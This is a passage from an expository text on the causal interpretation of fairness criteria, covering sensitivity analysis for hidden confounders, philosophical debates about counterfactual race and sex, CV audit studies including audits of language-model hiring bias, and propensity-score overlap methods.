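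Discrimination against group 1 can go undetected in the same way. Suppose the two percentages are swapped, so that 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have a guarantor, and being in group 1 lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 0.20. The bank then approves 30% of group 0. It also approves 30% of group 1, because it approves half of those with a guarantor and nobody without one. Conditional parity therefore holds despite the discrimination.

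In an audit, a rough cancellation is enough to hide an effect, because with a few hundred applicants a gap of two or three points is hard to tell from zero. Researchers who work with causal graphs often assume that exact cancellation does not occur, an assumption called faithfulness. Fawkes and colleagues report the usual defence, that effects are unlikely to balance so precisely. This is reasonable for exact equality, but it gives an auditor little protection against rough cancellation.

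### Sensitivity analysis and the omitted-variable formula

Since the data cannot rule out a hidden cause, statisticians ask how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, trace this approach back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer, and they describe its logic in four steps:

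1. Choose a strength for the hidden cause's influence on the treatment, the outcome or both.
2. Estimate the treatment effect as if that strength were correct.
3. Repeat with other strengths until the estimate is no longer distinguishable from zero.
4. Ask an expert whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. If it is not, conclude that the effect is real.

*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) divides sensitivity analysis methods into those that bound the effect for each strength of confounding and those that find the strength needed to explain the effect away. An auditor who has found a gap can use either. If the auditor has found conditional parity, there is no effect to explain away, and bounds are more useful because they show how large an effect confounding could be masking.

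The oldest tool is the formula for omitted-variable bias. Suppose the correct regression includes the hidden cause:

E[Y | A, X, U] = α + τA + γX + δU

Here τ is the effect of the attribute and δ is the effect of U. An analyst who leaves U out obtains a different coefficient on A,

β = τ + δη

where η is the gap between the groups in the average of U, with X held fixed. In the guarantor example δ is 0.5 and η is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the bias δη is −0.20. That is the whole of the observed gap when τ = 0, and it exactly cancels the effect when τ = 0.20.

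The auditor knows neither δ nor η, but can work out which pairs of values would explain a gap of −0.20. If a guarantor raised approval by 0.25, the share of applicants with one would have to differ by 80 points between the groups. A yes-or-no factor that changed approval by less than 0.20 could not explain the whole gap, because shares cannot differ by more than 100 points. For an observed gap of zero, the formula gives τ = −δη. If experts agree that no unrecorded factor changes approval by more than 0.3 or differs between the groups by more than 20 points, any hidden effect is at most 0.06 in either direction. These calculations assume a single hidden cause that has the same effect in both groups.

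### Rosenbaum's Γ

In 1987 the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed a measure that concerns only the link between U and the attribute. Let πᵢ be the probability that person i belongs to group 1, given both the covariates and U. For any two people i and j with the same recorded covariates, the model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ πᵢ(1 − πⱼ) / [πⱼ(1 − πᵢ)] ≤ Γ

The middle term is the ratio of their odds of being in group 1. When Γ = 1, the odds are equal and unconfoundedness holds. When Γ = 2, one of two people who look alike in the records may have up to twice the other's odds. In the guarantor example, 100 of the 400 applicants with a guarantor are in group 1, so their odds are 1 to 3. Of the 600 applicants without a guarantor, 400 are in group 1, so their odds are 2 to 1. The ratio is 6, so Γ must be at least 6 to allow for this hidden cause.

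To use the measure, we match each member of group 0 with a member of group 1 who has the same covariates. Pairs in which the bank approved both people or refused both carry no information about a difference between the groups. With approval rates of 50% and 30%, random matching of the 500 pairs gives about 175 in which the bank approved only the member of group 0 and 75 in which it approved only the member of group 1. If the group has no effect, the approved person in each of these 250 pairs has a 50% chance of being from group 0 when Γ = 1, and a chance of up to Γ/(1 + Γ) when Γ is larger.

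At Γ = 1.5 that chance is 0.6, and a split of 175 or more out of 250 would occur less than once in a thousand times. At Γ = 2 the chance is two thirds, and such a split would occur about 15% of the time. The auditor's evidence of an effect remains significant at the conventional 5% level up to a Γ of about 1.85. The guarantor's Γ is well above that, so anyone who knew about guarantors would distrust the finding. The calculation is conservative because it allows U to determine approval almost perfectly, which few real factors do.

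### The E-value

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 to give medical researchers a single number to report. It uses risk ratios. If the two groups' rates have the ratio RR, with the larger rate on top, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A hidden cause could account for the whole ratio if its associations with the attribute and the outcome, beyond what the covariates explain, were both as large as E, but not if both were smaller.

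The formula comes from an upper limit on the ratio that confounding can produce. If U is up to r times as common in one group as in the other, and raises the outcome's rate by a factor of up to s, that limit is rs/(r + s − 1). Setting r and s both equal to E and the limit equal to RR gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), and the E-value is the larger solution.

In the guarantor example, RR is 0.50/0.30, or 1.67, and E is about 2.7. Guarantors are 3 times as common in group 0 and raise approval by a factor of 3.5. Both figures exceed 2.7, so the guarantor is strong enough to explain the disparity.

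With conditional parity, RR is 1 and so is E, because there is no observed disparity for confounding to explain. To assess whether confounding could be hiding a disparity, the auditor should choose an effect large enough to matter and apply the formula to the ratio between that effect and the observed one. In the last column of the table, the bank would approve 60% of all applicants if the officer believed they were in group 1, and 40% otherwise, so the true ratio is 1.5. A hidden cause could conceal this effect if both of its associations were about 2.4.

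### Benchmarks against observed covariates

Is 2.7 a lot? Nothing in the number itself tells an expert what to compare it with. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett dealt with this in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020) by rewriting the omitted-variable formula in terms of explained variation, which an analyst can also calculate for the covariates in the data:

|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)) × s_Y / s_A

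U explains a share R²_A of the variation in the attribute that the covariates leave unexplained, and a share R²_Y of the variation in the outcome that the covariates and the attribute leave unexplained. The standard deviations of these unexplained parts are s_A for the attribute and s_Y for the outcome.

The guarantor explains about 17% of the remaining variation in group membership and about 22% of the remaining variation in approvals. With s_Y/s_A equal to 0.96, the formula again gives a bias of 0.20. Cinelli and Hazlett also define a robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in each that U would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. Here it is about 19%.

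Credit score can serve as a benchmark for a hidden cause. Suppose it is the strongest recorded predictor of approval, and a hidden cause equally strong would explain 5% of the remaining variation in group membership and 10% of the remaining variation in approvals. The bias would be about 7 points, so 13 of the 20 points would remain. An auditor can then ask someone who knows the bank whether officers rely on anything outside the file that matters more than credit score and differs more between the groups. Officers who interview applicants might rely on such information. No benchmark can rule out a hidden cause stronger than every recorded one, but the comparison shows what a defender of the finding has to believe.

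### Bounds for causal fairness

Kilbertus and colleagues brought sensitivity analysis to fair prediction in 2019. They studied counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction be the same as if that person had belonged to another group. In one task, they predicted first-year grades at American law schools from college grades and admission-test scores, with race as the attribute. They built a predictor that is fair if nothing hidden affects both college grades and test scores. Then they let the unexplained parts of the two be correlated, worked out each student's counterfactual under that assumption, and measured how much the predictions changed.

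Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation rose above zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose quickly again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rapid rise and numerical instability caused the last. At every level of correlation, the predictor was less unfair than two ordinary predictors, including one that ignored race. Data from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service gave similar results. However, the hidden causes in the study link the covariates with each other, and none links race with the outcome, so the study does not test unconfoundedness.

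Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for hidden causes that the attribute shares with the outcome, a mediator or the other covariates. They split the gap between groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious part that reflects common causes. Within each part, they separate the terms that the data determine from those that confounding could distort, and replace each uncertain term with the largest and smallest values that a sensitivity model allows. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval would be valid under the same assumptions.

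Their parameter, also called Γ, differs from Rosenbaum's. It comes from an extension of a model by Zhiqiang Tan, which compares a person's odds of being in group 1 before and after U is known. In the guarantor example, the odds are even at first and become 1 to 3 or 2 to 1, so the largest change is a factor of 3. The same hidden cause has Γ = 3 on Tan's scale and Γ = 6 on Rosenbaum's, so a reported Γ means little unless the model is also named.

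Schröder and colleagues also train predictors to keep the worst case within the bounds close to zero. They compare a standard neural network, a "naïve" one that is fair if there are no hidden causes, and their robust one. They simulate 20,000 people for each of several settings. The table gives the average bounds over five runs in one setting, where the hidden cause affects both the attribute and the outcome. Its last column measures accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

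| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Naïve | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.76 |

The robust predictor does best on fairness, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The naïve predictor's direct effect varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about as large as the gap between its direct effect and the robust predictor's. At the next higher setting, the robust predictor's accuracy fell to 0.52 while the naïve predictor's stayed at 0.80, and a model that is close to guessing can't treat groups very differently. The simulated hidden cause also barely varies, with a variance of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. The "confounding level" that Schröder and colleagues raise from 1 to 4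 is the hidden cause's average, and raising it shifts everyone's probabilities together but does little to make the groups differ.

Schröder and colleagues then applied their method to data on people imprisoned for drug offences from the US Survey of Prison Inmates. They treated prison history as a mediator and set Γ to 2 to allow for citizenship and the family's criminal history as possible hidden causes. The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white than for white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar ones. The true effect of race in these data is unknown, so the comparison shows that the method evens out predictions but not that the bounds contain the true effect. The derivation of the bounds is the more lasting contribution, because an auditor can apply it to an existing model, raise Γ step by step, and see how much unfairness is possible at each level.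 Schröder and colleagues also extend the derivation to FACE.

Data can have defects other than hidden common causes. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, adapted sensitivity analysis to measurement errors and other biases in datasets. Across 14 standard datasets and three kinds of classifier, they found that even minor biases could undermine assessments based on the usual parity metrics.

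More recent work has made the general tools easier to use. The 2025 copula method expresses confounding as a single number ρ between −1 and 1, which measures the non-causal association between treatment and outcome. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses one general model that includes Rosenbaum's and Tan's models as special cases.

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, include a sensitivity check in a proposed audit of credit decisions. Their Causal Harm Rate is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their sex changed along the causal paths that the lender has declared unacceptable. They simulated 10,000 applicants to match published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority, added a direct penalty for women, and found a rate of 0.43. They then added a hidden cause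 of increasing strength. At the greatest strength, the lower confidence limit was still about 0.21, above the compliance threshold of 0.05. In a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit records, the rate was 0.20 and its lower limit never fell below 0.17.

These margins depend on the causal graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left the direct arrow from sex to the decision out of the graph, the rate in the simulated data dropped from 0.43 to 0.01, and the audit did not detect the penalty. This change was far larger than any produced by a hidden cause on their grid. Another result casts doubt on the measure itself. In a different version of the simulation, the penalty falls on applicants over 55, and age does not depend on sex in the equations they give. Sex therefore can have no effect through age, yet they report a Causal Harm Rate of 0.39.

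## Consistency: what it means to change a person's race or sex

Unconfoundedness is a claim about the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0), so it presupposes that both exist. Consistency, Y = Y(A), links them to the data, but only if "setting A to 1" refers to one definite change. In a drug trial, it means that the patient takes the pill. For race and sex, we have to specify what changes, when in a person's life it changes, and what stays the same.

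Suppose a bank has refused a woman a loan. "If she had been a man" could mean that the loan officer had seen a man's name on the same form. It could also mean that she had been conceived male, in which case her schooling, job and savings might all have been different and she might never have applied. Whether she would have got the loan can depend on which meaning an analyst has in mind, and the records do not show which one that is.

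### Holland's objection

Some statisticians deny that such questions have causal answers. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) argues that only things that could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment can be causes. Whatever receives the treatment, called the unit, must be able to receive either version of it. A pupil's schooling can be a cause by this standard, because the same pupil could have followed a different programme. Holland excludes race and gender because, in his view, changing either would make the pupil a different unit.

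Holland compares three explanations of a good exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" is causal, since it implies that she would have done worse without the coaching. "She did well because she is a woman" means only that women did better than men on the exam. "She did well because she studied" is a doubtful case, because an experimenter could stop her from studying but could hardly make her study.

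If Holland is right, a member of group 0 has no Y(1), so the derivation from conditional parity to "no effect" fails at its first step. Conditional parity can then describe only an association.

Not everyone accepts the restriction. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes the economist James Heckman's reply that Holland confused a practical problem with a theoretical one, since we can define an effect even if no experiment could measure it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks it matters whether race can vary while a person's other characteristics stay fixed, not whether the pupil would remain the same individual. If race can't vary in this way, we can't separate what it causes from what it merely indicates.

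### Too many versions

Weinberger adds that the usual problem with race is that there are too many possible interventions. An experimenter might change a person's appearance, change how others see that person, or imagine the person in a society without racial disparities. One philosopher has imagined editing a fetus's genes. Such an edit would not help a job candidate who wants to know why a firm rejected her last week, because a person whose life had been different from birth might never have applied.

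Defining the change as a change in perceived race or sex removes only some of the ambiguity. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that signalling race by postcode in an experiment could give a different result from signalling it by name. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an employer who discriminates only against women with a certain level of "femininity".

Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants from group 0. It also approves half of the group 1 applicants whom officers identify by surname, but only 30% of those whom they identify by accent. At a branch where officers identify a quarter of group 1 by accent, the group's approval rate is

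0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.45

and the gap is −0.05. At a branch where they identify three quarters by accent, the rate is 0.35 and the gap is −0.15. Officers at the two branches behave identically. The potential outcome depends on the version v as well as on the group, so we should write it Y(1, v), and no single number Y(1) exists for an applicant whom the officers would approve by surname and refuse by accent.

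Rahmattalabi and Xiang still regard the average over versions as a causal effect, but with a different interpretation. An auditor who reports such an average should say which mix of versions it covers, because the average may not hold at a branch that interviews more people. The effects of different versions can also cancel out. If Binkyte and colleagues' employer favoured all other women enough to offset the ones it rejected, conditional parity would hold even though many women's results depended on their sex.

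A legal case can depend on how the same ambiguity is resolved. Weinberger discusses an example from Robin Dembroff, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman, in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The employer would have kept a woman married to a man, which suggests discrimination by sex, but would also have fired a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Both comparisons change the employee's sex and leave "everything else" alone, but one keeps the husband and the other keeps the same-sex marriage. Weinberger concludes that facts about the individual cannot settle which comparison to use. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court chose the one that keeps the partner's sex fixed.

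### Interference

Y(a) also lacks a single value when there is interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on other people's attributes. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women in a row. The recruiter may view a fourth woman more favorably, or may decide it's time to pick a man. Binkyte and colleagues point out that employees may prefer applicants who share their political beliefs, so each hire affects the next.

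When applicants compete for one job, interference is unavoidable. Suppose two people apply, and the employer prefers any man to any woman and chooses between applicants of the same sex by tossing a coin.

| Chance of getting the post | Rival is a man | Rival is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a man | 1/2 | 1 |
| Applicant is a woman | 0 | 1/2 |

Changing one applicant from a man to a woman lowers that applicant's chance of being hired by 1/2, whether the rival is a man or a woman. If we instead compare a world in which both applicants are women with one in which both are men, each applicant's chance is 1/2 in both worlds, because there is one post for two people. On this reading the ATE is zero, even though the employer never hires a woman when a man is available.

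The same thing happens whenever an employer fills a fixed number of posts. An employer with ten vacancies and a hundred applicants would hire 10% whether they were all women or all men, so it would satisfy FACE however it chose among them. Conditional parity can detect the discrimination. If the sex of each of the two applicants is random, men get the post three quarters of the time and women one quarter, and the gap of −1/2 equals the effect of changing one applicant's sex. In a competition, therefore, "the effect of sex" should mean the effect of changing one person's sex while the other applicants stay the same.

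### Three replies to Holland

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, move the treatment from the person to the decision-maker. The unit is now an employer or prosecutor with a case to decide, and the treatment is the race or sex that this decision-maker perceives. An experimenter can change a perception even if nobody can change a race. The treatment also has a date. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, as Rahmattalabi and Xiang also recommend. (If a police officer and later a prosecutor both perceive the suspect's race, the analyst has to say whose perception counts.)

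Kohler-Hausmann lists the assumptions this reply requires. Two of them are that all decision-makers have the same notion of each group and that how they come to perceive a person's group doesn't matter. The bank that responds differently to surnames than to accents violates the second assumption. Kohler-Hausmann also quotes Greiner and Rubin's admission that the method depends on a willingness to hold the decision-maker blameless for what happened earlier.

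In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow divide race into elements, such as skin tone, name, dialect and neighbourhood, and study them one at a time. They recommend either exposing people to a racial cue and measuring how they respond, or comparing members of the same group who differ in one element. The element that matters may vary from place to place. Wasow and Sen's lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), cite research which found that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnic category in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, while ethnic category explains more in Guatemala.

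The bundle view gives each study a definite treatment, but it doesn't explain how an element relates to race. Weinberger objects that a name on a CV is a proxy for race, not a part of it. Experimenters choose names that change what the employer learns about the applicant's race, and a list of elements doesn't explain why that is the right choice.

Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, concede to Holland that no reasonable intervention on race exists. They propose to intervene on the covariates instead. In a regression of health on race and socioeconomic status, they interpret the coefficient on race as the inequality that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as white people. With the notation used here,

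remaining gap = Σₓ P(X=x | A=0) × E[Y | A=1, X=x] − E[Y | A=0]

The bank in Table 2 approves 70% of group 1 applicants in region 1 and 10% in region 2, and 80% of group 0 live in region 1. If group 1 were split between the regions in the same way as group 0 and the bank kept these rates, it would approve 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of group 1, compared with 52% of group 0. The raw gap of −0.30 would become +0.06, in group 1's favour. Under conditional parity, this remaining gap is always zero.

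This calculation requires us to imagine changing an applicant's region, but not the applicant's group. Unconfoundedness and consistency must therefore hold for region, the covariate, so that a member of group 1 who moved to region 1 would get the approval rate of those who already live there. Kohler-Hausmann asks why we should expect the link between race and health to stay the same in a society that had equalised wealth and neighbourhoods. Her question matters most for changes to whole populations. If half of group 1 moved, lenders might well change what they associate with the group, whereas one family's move would not change lenders' habits.

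### Audits with invented applicants

Audit experiments put Greiner and Rubin's reply into practice. In the usual design, researchers send employers invented CVs and choose the name on each one at random. The name is then independent of everything else on the CV and of everything about the employer, so

(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A

holds without any covariates. Positivity holds too, because every CV could have received either kind of name. A hidden cause like the guarantor in the previous section cannot bias the result.

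The modern CV audit largely follows *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented CVs. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with names common among white Americans and 6.45% of those with names common among Black Americans.

Consistency depends on what the names convey, and randomisation does not secure it. As Weinberger recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names from birth certificates, surveyed people about them, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which people did not recognise as Black even though they were more common among Black Americans. Even so, callback rates for the Black women's names ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony. Chance explains some of this spread, since each name appeared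 on only about 200 CVs, but "perceived as Black" may well have covered several versions of the treatment.

A name may also suggest more than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names. However, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite later studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about applicants' class and criminal records. An employer who rejects Lakisha because her name suggests a poor neighbourhood is responding to the name, so the rejection is part of the effect the experiment measures. Whether it is an effect of perceived race depends on whether perceiving race includes forming beliefs about class.

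Later audits are large enough to compare employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. The average difference between men's and women's names was close to zero, but this average concealed effects in both directions. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the difference had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

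### Audits of language models

Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which some employers use to screen CVs. The researchers can submit each CV under both names and so observe both potential outcomes, apart from random variation between runs.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, and Black men lower than comparable white men. An and colleagues estimate that if an employer used a fixed cut-off score, the chance of being hired would differ by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

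In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked for the better candidate, then swapped the names and asked again. Over 70 professions and 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women. Adding a line that stated the candidate's sex increased the preference, so a name and an explicit label were different versions of the treatment. When the models scored each CV separately, the average difference was negligible. A preference too small to matter in separate scores can still decide many forced choices between similar candidates, so an auditor needs to know whether applicants compete with each other.

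The text around the CV also affects the results. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing the names with subtler cues, such as a candidate's college, also produced differences.

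All three studies found that the models tended to favour women, but An and colleagues' results on race for men are the opposite of Karvonen and Marks's. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the effect sizes are out of date. The finding that results depend on the prompt is more useful. An auditor who tests a model with only a CV may find conditional parity, but an employer who adds a page about the company to the prompt may get decisions that violate it.

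### Is race part of what the analyst holds fixed?

Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, rejects the comparison on different grounds from Holland's. She takes the constructivist view that racial categories are products of slavery, segregation and other institutions, which still shape where people live, what they earn and how others see them. If these conditions are part of what it is to be Black in the United States, an analyst who holds them fixed while changing race has removed part of the treatment. This objection does not depend on how hard it is to change someone's race in practice. She compares the exercise to asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects an otherwise identical country, where nothing is left to vary once history, language and institutions are held fixed.

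Kohler-Hausmann makes a constitutive claim. She argues that unequal incomes are part of what the racial categories are, much as having a monarch is part of what it is to be a monarchy. Someone who says that race affects income instead treats race as a cause that is separate from income.

In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu uses an example to show how hard it can be to say who is "the same but for race". Jamal is a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart could be a pupil at the same school with a 3.7, a pupil there with a 3.9, to allow for the school's grade gap between Black and white pupils, or a pupil at the mostly white school nearby with a 3.82, to allow for the national gap. Hu argues that causal facts do not determine which counterpart is the right one, because the gaps are equally real.

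Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the objection to perceived race. They argue that a prosecutor perceives a suspect's record and race together. Having no prior arrests may seem ordinary for a white suspect but surprising for a Black suspect, because Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest. A white suspect arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, looks out of place there, while a Black suspect does not. Giving a Black suspect and a white suspect identical files therefore makes them more alike in one respect and less alike in another.

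Similarly, in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger CV raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. The same credentials seem to have counted for less under a Black name. The potential outcomes are still well-defined, because the conditional effect at X=x is the effect of changing the name on a CV with contents x, even if employers read those contents differently under the two names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the usual statistical term for this, "interaction", because it suggests that race and credentials have separate meanings that then combine. Their objection is about how to describe the effect, and an experimenter would measure the same number under either description.

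The objection is stronger when an analyst goes on to judge whether anyone discriminated. Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at similar rates when the alleged offences, prior arrests and other recorded facts were the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this is evidence of little discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat the same record in the same way. If police arrest members of group 1 for half of their offences and members of group 0 for a quarter, two prior arrests imply about four offences in group 1 and eight in group 0. A prosecutor who treats equal records equally then satisfies conditional parity but is harsher on group 1 for the same past conduct.

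### Signals for a social category

Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct but denies that this rules out counterfactual tests. Kohler-Hausmann had imagined a society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, whom they recognise by their purple capes and sticks. She argued that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss what matters about the society. Weinberger agrees that the cape doesn't explain why Royals have privileges. But putting a cape on a commoner is a good way to find out whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently.

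The test works because the cape normally indicates rank. Weinberger calls such an experiment a signal manipulation. The researcher sets the signal to the value it would have if the person belonged to the other category, without changing the category. Similarly, the importance art buyers attach to authenticity is a social product, and no one can turn a forgery into an original. But a researcher could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

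Signals can also vary without an experimenter. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway (2006) compared the racial mix of drivers police stopped by day with the mix at night, when officers find it harder to see who is driving. If the share of Black drivers among those stopped is higher by day, and nothing else relevant differs between day and night, officers are probably using race. This comparison doesn't require changing any driver's race or history.

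The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not dispute the moral conclusions of much audit research. In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu accepts that treating Jamal worse than Greg when their CVs are identical is evidence of discrimination, and denies only that discrimination consists in such a gap. She observes that researchers equalise the CVs but not the applicants' favourite colours, a choice that already reflects a view about what employers may take into account. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) adds that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, rather than Katie with Claire, because of what the names mean socially. Weinberger agrees that deciding which signals count as signals for race takes sociological and moral judgement.

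### Which uses of conditional parity survive

Conditional parity keeps a clear causal meaning when someone makes decisions from a file and A is a signal in that file, such as a name or a stated sex. "Setting A to 1" then means changing the signal. If unconfoundedness and positivity also hold, conditional parity means that the signal made no difference to the distribution of decisions at any value of the covariates. This is true on any theory of what race is. The constitutive objection applies when we infer from "the name made no difference" that "the employer did not discriminate", because that inference needs an argument that the employer was right to treat identical files identically.

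This reading fits records of real decisions less well than it fits experiments. An experimenter chooses the signal, but in a bank's records some officers learned an applicant's group from a surname, some from an accent and some from a conversation. An estimate from those records averages the effects of these different signals in unknown proportions.

Claims about the effect of sex or race over a whole life are harder to make precise. For sex, we can specify a definite change, conception with the other sex chromosome, but a comparison that holds income, education or occupation fixed does not measure the total effect of that change. For race, there is no comparable change. A child of a different race would ordinarily have had different parents, so "if she had been born white" is incomplete until we specify which family she would have been born into.

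For outcomes that nobody decides, such as income or health, there is often no single perceiver and no signal to change. VanderWeele and Robinson's reading is the most defensible in those cases. For example, Vologdin and colleagues' criterion requires earning more than $50,000 to be independent of sex given hours worked. If the data met this criterion, and if changing hours had the effect on pay estimated from the data, women would be as likely as men to earn that much once they worked the same hours. Sex could still affect income, because it may be one reason women and men work different hours.

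## Positivity, estimation and tests of independence

Positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that an analyst can check by counting. The analyst sorts the records into strata and looks for any that contain only one group. Fairness data often have many such strata, and adding covariates, the usual way to make unconfoundedness more credible, creates more.

### How comparable people run out

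Ten yes-or-no covariates divide applicants into 1,024 possible strata, and twenty divide them into more than a million. With twenty, a bank with 1,000 applicants would have hardly any two in the same stratum. More data will fill a stratum that lacks one group only because it has few applicants, but it won't help if the covariates determine the attribute. No man has a degree from a women's college, for example, and in a segregated city an applicant's street, school and surname may together almost determine race. Holding all three fixed deals with many possible confounders but leaves an auditor with hardly any applicants of different races to compare.

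The propensity score, e(x) = P(A=1 | X=x), is the share of group 1 among people with covariates x. Scores very close to 0 or 1 satisfy positivity but still make estimates unstable.

Adult, the dataset of American incomes to which Vologdin and colleagues applied their criteria, has a column for each person's place in the household, with values that include "husband" and "wife". Almost all the husbands are men and almost all the wives are women, so an analyst who holds this column fixed has nearly fixed sex as well. Khademi and colleagues used Adult to estimate the effect of sex on income. They do not list their covariates, but they had 45 after giving each category its own yes-or-no variable. The six numerical columns and the categories of employer, marital status, occupation, household position and race add up to exactly 45, so "husband" and "wife" were probably among the covariates.

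Khademi and colleagues' diagnostics also suggest poor overlap. Before matching, the average propensity scores of women and men in Adult were 3.35 standard deviations apart. Two bell curves that far apart share about 9% of their area. In their other real dataset, of police stops in New York, the distance was 1.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to a shared area of about 56%.

### Trimming and overlap weights

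Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank from three regions, and region is the only covariate.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, approved | 0.6 (228 of 380) | 0.4 (40 of 100) | 0.2 (4 of 20) |
| Group 1, approved | 0.3 (6 of 20) | 0.3 (30 of 100) | 0.2 (76 of 380) |
| Gap | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Propensity score | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The ATE is 0.4 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.14. Most of it comes from region 1, where only 20 applicants belong to group 1. If the bank had approved one more of them, the ATE would have been −0.12, so a single decision out of 1,000 moves the estimate by two percentage points.

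Trimming removes people whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. A common rule, which Richard Crump and colleagues proposed in 2009, keeps only scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Overlap weights, which Fan Li, Kari Lock Morgan and Alan Zaslavsky introduced in 2018, keep everyone but give each stratum a weight proportional to its size times e(x)(1 − e(x)). This product is largest when the two groups are equally common in the stratum and zero when only one group is present.

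| Average | People it describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | All applicants | −0.14 |
| Trimmed | Region 2 only | −0.10 |
| Overlap-weighted | 57% weight on region 2, 22% on each of the others | −0.12 |
| Effect on group 1 | Mostly region 3 | −0.03 |

All four numbers are correct, but they apply to different populations. Trimming discards 800 of the 1,000 applicants, including everyone in the region where the bank treats group 1 worst. An auditor who reports −0.10 as "the effect at this bank" would mislead readers. Ordinary regression has the same problem, though less visibly. A least-squares regression of approval on group, with a separate intercept for each region, gives −0.12 because it weights the regional gaps as overlap weighting does.

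Conditional parity makes all these averages zero, so a clearly non-zero estimate of any of them is evidence that parity is violated at some covariate values. An estimate of zero from a trimmed sample applies only to the people who remain in it.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

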